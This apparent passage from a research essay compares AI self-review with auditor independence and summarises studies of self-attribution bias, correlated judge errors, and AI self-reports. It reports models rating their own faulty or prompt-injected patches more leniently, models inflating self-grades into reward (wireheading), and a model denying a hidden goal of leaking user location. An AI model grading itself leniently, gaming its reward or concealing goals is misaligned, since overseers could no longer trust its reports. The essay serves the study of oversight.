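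The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, counting a tie as half. Random ratings would score about 0.5 and perfect ones 1.

The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.89 when the model rated its patch in the same turn, and 0.92 in a follow-up turn. At those rates, the judge would misorder about one in a hundred such pairs in a fresh context, eleven in the same turn and eight in a follow-up turn. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but the caption to the matching chart describes GPT-5 rating its own code, so it is unclear which model produced these figures. Either way, they seem to come from one model on one task.

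The ratings rose most for the faulty patches, which brought their ratings closer to those of the working patches. Changing the pass mark can't undo that, though raising it by a point would correct for a judge that added a point to everything it had written.

In one setting, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction. The harm depends on the starting rate, since a rise from 1 to 5 per cent is less alarming than one from 15 to 75 per cent. In the simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the conversation presented the leak as its own action. Extreme shifts toward harsher ratings also occurred, but they were five to ten times rarer.

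The effect was strongest when the model really had written the code. When the judge rated another model's patches in the same turn or a follow-up, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a reviewing model on stored code written by others could therefore see excellent results, then get much poorer ones when the model reviews its own code. But ratings also shifted in computer-use scenarios where the model had not taken the action. And seven of ten models rated essays from outside the experiment more harshly, on average, when the conversation presented the essays as their own. Gemma 3's ratings fell by 2.4 points out of 10.

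Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating risky code. Longer reasoning weakened the bias in some cases but did not consistently reduce it. In a fresh context, they told a model that it had written a patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. A given model's average scores typically stayed within half a point out of 10 across these conditions. The large shifts came when the patch appeared among the model's own replies.

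### Errors a model has already written

A related problem appears even when nobody asks for a rating. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put identically worded wrong answers, such as one plus one equals three, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model could then continue. A model that corrects the user but leaves the same error in its own reply must know enough to correct it.

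Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and measures it as the proportional drop in the recovery rate. If a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors when they are in the user's message, but from only 28 of the same 100 when they are in its own text, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65 per cent. The average was 64.5 per cent across 14 models that have publicly downloadable weights and answer without reasoning first. For Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, it was 41.4 per cent.

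Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that developers train on. People who write sample answers submit finished work, so the examples rarely show a writer noticing a mistake and correcting it. In five common training sets, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might mark a change of mind. In two sets that came from reasoning models, the median examples contained 30 and 170 such words. Further training a small model on 5,306 examples rich in corrections cut its blind spot by 76 per cent.

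Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average without any training. Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off, recovered from errors in its own text 4.5 per cent of the time with reasoning off. This rose to 79.3 per cent with "Wait" added and 89.4 per cent with reasoning on, using the same weights in all three cases. However, the three main datasets contain only errors, so they cannot show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, just as the number of errors an auditor finds does not show how often the auditor objects to correct figures.

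The planted errors may also overstate how curable the blind spot is. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and missed on their own, and moved each one into the user's message. The models then caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors a model knows enough to catch, but with so few caught, a fresh context may do little against a model's natural errors.

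Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's test, but reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured. The difference may arise because Tsui's models could still revise an unfinished reply, which reasoning models learn to do in training, whereas a model rating its own patch has already finished it and only has to grade it.

Tsui also examined the activations of two small models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen. The activations differed in a consistent way depending on whether an error was in the model's text or the user's. Subtracting that difference while a model processed its own error made it correct itself more often. This fits the finding that a patch's place in the conversation matters more than a statement about who wrote it.

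Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose a mathematical explanation of the blind spot in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. A model writes one piece of text at a time, and each step changes its internal state. Their theory combines these steps into a single operator, whose spectral radius ρ (the size of its largest eigenvalue) indicates whether the effect of an early error grows or fades. They claim that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then persists and the rest of the text comes to agree with it. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" prompts self-correction only if its relative effect on the internal state, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

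The claim about "Wait" does not hold up. The algebra in the proof requires an effect *below* the threshold, the opposite of the claim, and a short verbal argument then reverses that condition. The formula also gives odd results. If ρ is 1.2, the threshold is about −0.09, so any word would remove the blind spot. If ρ is 0.9, the threshold is about 0.05, but according to the theory such a model has no blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions matched measured blind spots with a typical error of 3.2 per cent. Other researchers would have to reproduce this result before the theory could count as an explanation.

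### When a model's grade is its reward

The ratings in these experiments had no consequences for the model. A model's grades of its own answers can affect it during training if the developer uses them as the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. Africa and Ting (2025) tested this arrangement in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* "Wireheading" means manipulating the measure of success instead of succeeding. The word comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains kept stimulating themselves instead of seeking food.

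In theory, a model that maximizes its total reward will inflate its own grades. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the model can always award itself 1, and honest work earns at most *r*, which is less than 1. The model then gives up at least 1 − *r* of reward in each round of honest work. Later rewards cannot make up the loss, because the model can award itself 1 in every later round whatever it does now. If its honest summaries earn 0.2, it gives up 0.8 each time.

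Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, for 500 rounds on arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarising news. In the first condition, an outside score set the reward. In the second, the model also graded itself, but its grade did not affect the reward. In the third, its grade was the reward. In that third condition, Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 under outside scoring. Mistral also inflated its arithmetic grades, but still got three-quarters of the answers right.

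The gap between grade and accuracy on summaries was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not. Part of the 0.55 may come from the scoring method, ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary and so gives low scores to good summaries that use different words. The 0.37 difference between the two gaps is therefore a better estimate of how much the reward added. When the grade did not set the reward, grades showed little or no inflation on arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear.

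A model rewarded according to its own grades is like an auditor whose fee depends on how highly he rates his own work. The auditor would face a self-interest threat as well as a self-review threat, and a fixed fee would remove only the first. Similarly, removing the model's self-assigned grade from its reward eliminated much of the grade inflation. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence whether people keep using them. They could not test this in their experiment.

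### Models released in 2026

Newer models still respond to signs of authorship, though the effects are often small. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and all ten then rated the selections from 1 to 7. Because the models wrote none of the text, a judge could not recognise its own style. Without authorship labels, the judges' apparent preference for their own selections disappeared once the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that put at least 81 per cent of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

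The judges again showed a preference when selections were labelled "your own selection" or "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and the others about 4.5, whoever had really made them, and all ten judges favoured the ones labelled as their own. Relative to the seven-point scale, this 0.4-point gap is about as large as the half point out of 10 that Khullar and colleagues treated as minor, so it may not contradict the finding that stated authorship barely matters. Stories also have no right answer, so a label can influence judgments of them more. Anyone who wants a fresh opinion should leave the author's name out of the request.

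Hiding the author does not remove all favouritism, because the model's style and habits remain in the work. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of models on scientists' requests, GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of three judges but gave itself an extra 0.83 points, after adjustment for its strictness and the quality of its work. That is about twice the gap between the top two models. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) reports that all eleven models it tested favoured their own conversations, by 2.6 points on average. The choice of judge had a much larger effect, since the judges' average scores ranged from about 40 to 72 out of 100.

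### A fresh context as a safeguard

The simplest remedy for self-attribution bias is to copy the action into a new session and ask the model to judge it there. Audit firms use a similar safeguard when they have someone outside the team review the work. In the code test, the AUROC was 0.89 in the original session and 0.99 in a new one. Other experiments have found smaller benefits or none.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 items, including programs and technical documents, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A fresh session that saw only the finished item found 1.4 of the five errors on average, with 3.1 false alarms. A single review with the full history also found 1.4, with 4.2 false alarms. A second review in that session found 1.1, with 4.4 false alarms. The fresh session was reliably better than the second review, but not reliably better than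 the single review.

Song's first version claimed a wider advantage, but the revised version dropped one run because its records could not be confirmed as the model's unedited output. The reviews also differed in language, with Korean in the original session and English in the fresh one. The errors were planted, whereas self-attribution bias is strongest when a model judges its own work. The study is therefore weak evidence that the benefit is either large or small.

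Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no benefit from having a different model judge corrections to a draft. They collected 85 drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to write in capitals, and offered a correction that a program had confirmed would work. The model that wrote the draft, still in its own conversation, rejected 15.3 per cent of the corrections. A different model in a fresh context rejected 20.4 per cent, and the difference could be chance. The models were mid-range, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The study also tested only whether models accept a correction, which is easier than finding an error. A valuer might readily accept a lower royalty rate if a colleague showed him the evidence, yet never look for that evidence himself.

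A fresh review by the same model can be useful. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models 116 programming problems, then had each review its own drafts in a separate call, without running the code. GPT-5.5 repaired 21 programs and broke six, raising its success rate from 71.6 to 84.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired three and broke three, so its rate stayed at 91.4 per cent. Neither model also reviewed its drafts in the original session, so the gain may come more from the second look than from the fresh context.

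The new session's judgment can also depend on what the user copies into it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) compared models judging an answer they had just given with models judging as outsiders. An outside judge that could see the reasoning behind the answer behaved much like the model that had just written it, and both differed from a judge that saw no reasoning. If the furniture maker pastes in its overtime program along with the model's explanation of why holidays count as ordinary days, the new instance may accept that explanation as readily as the old one did. The company should paste in the program and the staff's contracts but leave out the explanation.

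A fresh context is easy to provide, and the evidence supports using one as a first safeguard against a model's commitment to its earlier work. It is not always enough. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models favoured their own wrong answers about medical images even in a fresh context with the source hidden.

### Long tasks and questions about the model itself

Most of these experiments involved a few turns, but developers now give models tasks that last for hours or days. Khullar and colleagues did not test long tasks, or what happens when software summarizes a conversation that has grown too long for the model to continue. Suppose a model spends two days rebuilding a payroll system and the summary lists the holiday rules as finished and correct. A new session based on this summary starts with the conclusion it is supposed to check, much as Anthropic's automated researchers received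 earlier conclusions through their memory file.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical conversations of four different lengths. As a group, they ranked their own conversations higher than outside judges did at every length, and the gap did not change consistently as the conversations grew. One model, Opus, scored its own work more harshly than the others did. The judges were reading finished conversations, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model becomes more committed to a piece of work the longer it spends on it.

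None of these experiments asked a model about its own tendencies. A new session can review a patch or a summary without seeing the conversation that produced it, but a question such as "Do you approve unsafe code too easily?" is about the model's weights, which every session shares. A new session would have no earlier reply to defend, but it is unknown whether that would make its answer more accurate.

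## Why another copy of a model is not an independent auditor

If the furniture maker has a new session of the same model review its overtime program, that session runs on the same weights and may again treat public holidays as ordinary days, so the fault would go unnoticed a second time. This is a common-cause miss, and it can happen even if the model has no bias towards its own work. How likely it is depends on how often each reviewer misses a fault and how often both miss the same one.

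### The chance that both reviewers miss a fault

Suppose two reviewers each overlook a proportion *p* of faults. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss faults independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The chance that both overlook a fault is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If two reviewers each miss an error with probability *p*, and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is *p* × *p*. Correlation adds *r* × *p*(1 − *p*) to that chance, because *r* is defined as the extra chance divided by *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of one reviewer's misses.

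Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of 1,000 faulty programs. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 per cent (0.10 × 0.10), or 10 programs, so the second reviewer catches 90 of the 100 that the first missed. If the correlation between their misses, *r*, is 0.44, both miss about 5 per cent (0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09), or about 50 programs, and the second reviewer catches the other 50 or so. If the reviewers are identical, they miss the same 100 programs and the second catches none.

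The figure of 0.44 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which measured the average correlation between the errors of nine models choosing the better of two answers. The models came from seven developers, so the errors of copies of one model are probably more correlated.

A second reviewer whose errors correlate with the first's can add no more than a much less skilled independent one. Suppose the first reviewer misses 10 per cent of faults and an independent second reviewer misses 50 per cent. Together they miss 0.10 × 0.50, or 5 per cent. Two reviewers who each miss 10 per cent, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.44, also miss about 5 per cent together.

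### How many independent reviewers a panel is worth

Some developers and researchers ask several judges and take the majority verdict. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. The formula comes from survey sampling, and it compares how much a panel's average error varies by chance. With independent judges, the variance of the average is one judge's variance divided by *n*. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*, because errors that coincide do not cancel out. The panel is then only as reliable as a smaller independent one.

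Nine judges with a correlation (*r*) of 0.44 are equivalent to about two independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44)). A hundred would be equivalent to 2.24, and no number of them could be equivalent to more than 1/*r*, or 2.27. If the judges were identical, any number of them would be equivalent to one.

Kohli also gave the nine models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the panel worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The models all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and one in eleven of those answers was wrong. The majority verdict was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8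 per cent for the best single model.

Some of these sentence pairs were ambiguous, which could trip up any reviewer. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.456.

### A floor that more copies cannot lower

The panel formula suits reviewers who vote, but a company that repairs a program whenever any reviewer finds a fault needs to know the chance that every reviewer misses it. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate this chance with a model that safety engineers use for machines with backup parts.

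Suppose a proportion *c* of all faults lies in a blind spot that every copy of a model has, so no copy ever finds them. Each copy also misses some of the other faults, but only by chance, with probability *q* each time. The chance that *k* copies all miss a fault is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ᵏ

As *k* grows, *q*ᵏ shrinks towards zero but *c* does not change, so the proportion of faults that escape cannot fall below *c*, however many copies the company runs.

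Suppose a model misses 10 per cent of faults, and nine-tenths of those misses come from the blind spot. Then *c* is 0.09 and *q* is about 0.011. Two copies together miss 9.01 per cent of faults, and a thousand copies miss 9 per cent. One copy and an independent reviewer with the same miss rate would together miss only 1 per cent.

The floor, meaning the share of faults that would be missed however many reviewers were added, is hard to estimate in practice. For reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of faults and have a correlation of 0.44, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate a floor of about 4.6 per cent, but they accept a critic's point that this is only the highest value the two figures allow. The same figures also fit a case in which some faults are harder to find than others but none is impossible. Nine reviewers would then all miss the same 0.94 per cent of faults instead of 4.64 per cent, and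 a larger panel would miss fewer still. Comparing reviewers in pairs cannot distinguish the two cases, but comparing three at a time can. All three would miss the same 3.20 per cent of faults if none is impossible to find, and 4.65 per cent if the floor exists.

Whether more copies of one model help to catch a fault depends on the fault. If the model would think of public holidays on one attempt in five, ten copies would all forget them only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10 = 0.107). If it never thinks of them, the furniture maker gets ten approvals of a faulty program and may trust it more than after one. The company cannot tell from the approvals which case it is in.

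### How alike models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one data set, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. In another data set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

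Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, so anyone judging independence by company would have counted them as two reviewers.

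Two studies of judge panels disagree about how much the model family matters. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling e-commerce data, measured a correlation of 0.53 between the errors of judges from the same family and 0.34 between those of judges from different families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Kohli found a much smaller gap, with correlations of 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. Each of his three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

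*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares adding a second session of the same model with adding a session of another company's model. Song reused 150 errors from his earlier experiment, planted in items that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One fresh Claude session found 56 of the errors, two Claude sessions together found 64, and a Claude session with a GPT-5.4 session found 85. Song ran each kind of review three times, and the weakest pairing of Claude with GPT-5.4 found 67 errors, while the best pair of Claude sessions found 64.

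The formula for two reviewers also applies when their miss rates differ, if the geometric mean of the two variances replaces the variance term. In Song's main comparison, Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If the two had been independent, they would both have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they both missed 65, which implies a correlation of about 0.31. GPT-5.4 was a more independent reviewer than expected from the panel's correlation of 0.44, although both models missed the same errors in nearly half the cases.

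Song cautions that GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, since two GPT-5.4 sessions did almost as well as the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, scored no higher than a fresh Claude session. The mix of languages in his earlier experiment may also have lowered Claude's score, because a program matched the findings to a Korean answer key.

Other tests also favour an outside model. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a checker from the same family raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 66.5 to 74.0 per cent on questions that came with a misleading appeal to authority. A checker from another family did better on three of the four kinds of misleading cue. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that the best single model, GPT-5.5, caught 71.6 per cent of planted errors, while all the models together caught 83.3 per cent, including about two-fifths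 of those GPT-5.5 missed. Any extra reviewer will find some further errors, so this gain alone does not show that the extra reviewer has to be a different model. Song's comparison with a second session of the same model is more useful on that point.

### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors also distort grades. If a judge has no answer key and would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading, it marks that answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves in this way, especially models from their own company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because they could not recognise right answers to questions they would have got wrong.

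Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine language models judge the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41 per cent and Llama 51 per cent on multiple-choice versions of the questions with known answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for each model's accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

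A judge may also favour its relatives because it finds their writing familiar. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of models, and no judge rated its own text. Qwen was the strongest of the four, so a Qwen judge that prefers Qwen's answers is not necessarily biased. They therefore compared how different judges rated the same answers. Counting ties as half a win, Qwen's answers won 62.0 per cent of their comparisons when Qwen judged them and 54.4 per cent when the other three families did, a gap of 7.6 points. All four families showed such a gap, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and it remained after a check against human ratings.

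Answers from a judge's own family were also more predictable to it, word by word. Controlling for this predictability reduced the judges' preference for their own family by 61 per cent, which suggests that familiarity explains much of it, though Awuni and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation. The order of the answers mattered more than the family. When the experimenters swapped the two answers, the judges changed their choice 55.4 per cent of the time.

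*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the study of medical conversations, similarly found that judges ranked their own family's answers to a set of real medical questions 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges did. Those answers included the judge's own, so the result may partly reflect ordinary self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges scored other models in their families more generously, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

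### Grading an audit's independence

Auditing codes treat a firm as either independent of its client or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander instead grade each audit of an AI system from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, what the auditor shares with the system it audits, and who could have altered the evidence.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the two systems share | Who could have altered the evidence |
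|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators, reviewing themselves | The model family and version, tools and hosting | The system, whose own account is the evidence |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the model's provider, who keep the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before the record enters a log that outsiders witness |
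| 3 | A regulator, insurer or other third party that appoints and pays the auditor | No trained component | Only someone who can break the secure hardware that produces the record |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades because, Ghanem and Al-Bander reason, anyone who wants an undeserved clean opinion needs only one weak point. A regulator's auditor would get 0 overall if it used the company's own model to assess that model's account of events.

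They apply the grades to an AI system that compares a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags mismatches. In the simplest arrangement, the system writes a monthly statement about its own work, which gets 0 on all three counts. If the system missed a duplicate invoice with a changed payee, the statement will not mention it.

In the next case, the company's internal auditors run a second system, built on the same model family, over the provider's logs. The auditors are people from a different team, so the arrangement scores 1 for control and 1 for evidence. But it scores 0 for what the two systems share, and therefore 0 overall. The second system may miss the duplicate invoice for the same reason as the first. If someone at the company has rewritten the logs, nobody can tell.

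Finally, an outside firm repeats the work with another vendor's model and a conventional program that matches the documents by fixed rules and catches the duplicate invoice every time. The records also come from secure hardware, so nobody can quietly change them. This audit scores 2 for control and 3 for the other two, or 2 overall. It would reach 3 overall with the same technology, but only if someone other than the company appointed and paid the firm.

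Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an internal team using a second system would find and report 5.9 per cent of the faults that were visible in the logs but missed by the first system. The figure comes from assumptions rather than an experiment. They assume that each system misses 10 per cent of faults, that 90 per cent of those misses are common to both, and that the team reports 60 per cent of what it finds. The second system then catches 9.9 per cent of what the first one missed, and reporting 60 per cent of those gives 5.9 per cent. If 80 to 95 per cent of the misses are common and the team reports 40 to 80 per cent of what it finds, the result ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. The calculation leaves out faults the human auditors would find on their own, so it does not estimate how well an internal audit works.

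The model is more useful for comparing arrangements, although the results still depend on its assumptions. In the model, an outside firm that uses the same AI model family and records nobody can secretly alter finds and reports 8.9 per cent of the faults that depend on the reviewer's judgment. An internal team with a different AI model, a fixed program and secure records finds and reports 51.6 per cent. On these assumptions, using a different AI model helps more than using an outside reviewer. This is plausible for faults that a reviewer might overlook, but the internal team's advantage depends on the assumed 60 per cent chance that it reports what it finds. If a manager could block the report altogether, that advantage would disappear.

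This example also shows a weakness in taking the lowest grade. The internal team gets 1 overall, while an outside firm with 2 on every count gets 2, although the firm finds only 45.8 per cent of the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades, with the minimum as a summary, since a reader would learn more from "1, 3, 3" than from "1".

### Other vendors' models and human reviewers also miss hard cases

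The same evidence can count against asking for an outside model at all. The most correlated pair of models in Kohli's study came from two rival companies, and better models make more similar mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that engineers expect only 0.5 to 5 per cent of failures in deliberately varied electronic safety systems to have a common cause. By the same measure, the figure for the nine judges from seven developers is about 46 per cent.

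People share blind spots too. In 1986 the computer scientists Knight and Leveson reported that 27 versions of a program, written independently by different people to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the breast lesions radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI. If every reviewer struggles with the same cases, a company might reasonably wonder why it should pay for a different reviewer.

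A reviewer can be useful without being fully independent. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of faults, the share that both miss is 9.1 per cent when their misses have a correlation of 0.9, and 5 per cent when the correlation is 0.44. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and also found that the programs shared faults. But taking the majority answer from three programs was still more reliable on average than using one.

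People and models also differ in what they miss, which matters for the overtime program because its fault is an omission. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the instruction files that programmers write for AI coding agents. Comments about missing content made up 24.6 per cent of the human reviewers' comments and 5.4 per cent of the AI reviewers'. In 109 of the 139 cases where both had reviewed the same AI-written file, the humans raised a concern that the AI had missed. In a separate test, three AI reviewers examined changes that people had also reviewed, and together they raised only 6.9 per cent of the people's 1,912 concerns. The test did not count faults that only the AI reviewers found.

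*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in LLM judges of clinical notes. The judges were poor at noticing omissions, and neither extra votes nor better instructions made them reliable. In an earlier experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only a quarter to a third of either. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different tasks.

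Human reviewers also seem to differ more from one another. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models asked about the limitations of medical research papers tended to name the same ones, while experts named different, complementary ones. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study of software tests in which the models' errors clustered and the people's were widely spread. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to four to almost six independent judges. That comparison favors people, however, because the correct answers in his data were the annotators' majority answers.

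For the furniture maker, another company's model is a better second reviewer than another session of the same one, and a payroll clerk with the staff contracts is probably better than either. A fixed test may be the cheapest check. The clerk enters a week that contains a public holiday, works out the pay by hand and compares the results. The test will expose the fault whichever model wrote the program, but only if the clerk remembers to include the holiday.

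## How far an AI system's report on itself can be used as evidence

The payroll clerk can test the overtime program without questioning the model that wrote it. But if she asks, and the answer describes the treatment of public holidays as a guess, she will know what to test first. Auditors likewise get much of their information from the people they audit, and independence rules allow this.

### What auditors do with managers' claims

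Different assertions by a company need different tests. If the food company lists $8m of flour, sugar and biscuits among its assets, the auditor can check that the goods exist by picking entries from the list and looking for them in the warehouse. To check that the list is complete, she has to pick pallets in the warehouse and look for them on the list, because checking entries from the list can't reveal goods missing from it.

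A model's report on itself can contain both a description of a fault and a claim that the model has no others. A tester can use the description to try to reproduce the fault, but has to start from the model's behaviour to check the claim that there are no others.

Managers also make some claims in a signed letter to the auditor, known as written representations. They typically confirm that they have recorded every transaction and given the auditor all relevant information. The international standard ISA 580 requires auditors to obtain these letters. *ISA (Ireland) 580* (2022), published by Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, says that these representations are necessary evidence but are not sufficient "on their own about any of the matters with which they deal". An older edition from the FRC, the British regulator, says that even reliable representations do not change how much other evidence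 the auditor needs.

Managers know some things that no one else can. If the food company's directors say they intend to keep the biscuit brand for ten years, the auditor cannot inspect that intention. She can have them state it in a letter, then read the board's minutes to see whether they have been talking to buyers. If they have, she has reason to doubt the rest of the letter too.

Auditors still have good reason to ask managers for a representation letter, even though it proves so little. WIRC of ICAI's *SA 580 Written Representations*, a set of training slides from a regional council of India's accounting institute, gives two reasons. Managers may think harder about a statement they have to put in writing, and if they change the wording or refuse to provide the letter, the auditor learns that there may be a significant problem.

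### Managers who assess their own controls

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law that also contains the section 201 bans, requires a company's managers to assess themselves publicly by reporting each year whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting were effective at the end of the financial year. The statute, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Management assessment of internal controls*, then requires the company's auditor to "attest to, and report on" that assessment.

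Suppose the food company's managers report that their controls work, including a rule that two people approve every payment above $10,000. The auditor picks forty such payments and finds three with only one approval. She used the managers' report to choose which rule to test, but the finding comes from her own check of the payments.

GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) explains that in 2010 Congress exempted companies from the auditor's part if their publicly held shares were worth less than $75m. The law also exempts emerging growth companies, a category for some recently listed businesses. Managers of exempt companies still publish an assessment, and auditors still examine the accounts, but no outsider has to attest to what the managers say about the controls. The report recommended that the SEC consider requiring companies to disclose whether they had obtained an attestation. Without that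 disclosure, an investor may not know whether anyone has tested the managers' claim.

Auditing allows a self-assessment to be used as input, but someone else must test it and reach the conclusion that others rely on. An AI system's report on itself can be used in the same way if it contains information that the tester would otherwise lack.

### Models that describe what training did to them

Training changes a model's weights in ways that may affect answers nobody has yet asked for, so a model might have information about itself that outsiders lack. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) tested this by training models to predict features of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models did better than other models trained on the same record of their behaviour, so their advantage has to come from something outside that record. When the experimenters changed the models' behaviour,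 the models' predictions also changed.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on data that makes models more harmful in general. Some versions were trained on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Further training on correct answers or secure code then partly repaired them. At each stage, the researchers sent the models 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies and, separately, asked them to rate themselves on six scales, such as harmless to harmful and honest to dishonest. The conversation contained no examples of the models' own behaviour, so they could not have based their ratings on it.

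Measured harm and self-ratings both ran from 0 to 1, with 1 the worst. The versions trained on trivia had an average harm of 0.71 after the harmful training and 0.43 after the repair, compared with 0.07 for the original models. They rated themselves 0.62 after the harmful training and 0.14 after the repair. Across 15 versions, the rank correlation between measured harm and self-rating was 0.79, where 1 would mean that both measures put the versions in the same order.

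Measured harm fell by 39 per cent after the repair, and the self-rating fell by 77 per cent. The levels are not strictly comparable, because Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt but averaged the self-ratings. GPT-4.1 also graded the harm, so it was grading versions of itself. Even so, a developer who had relied on the self-ratings would have thought the repair more complete than it was. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that the models may have learned to call themselves harmful as another effect of the training, without any insight into their behaviour. They do not consider self-reports sufficient for oversight.

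### Models trained to confess

A model may be able to describe a fault but deny it when asked. Several groups have tried to train models to admit faults in a report separate from their main work. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model answered wrongly in half of them, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer was right.

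In the next test, the model worked on long tasks with a secret second goal. For example, it had to plan a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address, and its instructions told it to keep this confidential. Afterwards, the model was asked whether it had a hidden goal. The score, F1, combines the share of real cases found with the share of admissions that are true, and 1 is perfect. Before the training on facts, the model always denied having a hidden goal and scored 0. After the training, it scored 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1 per cent of cases.

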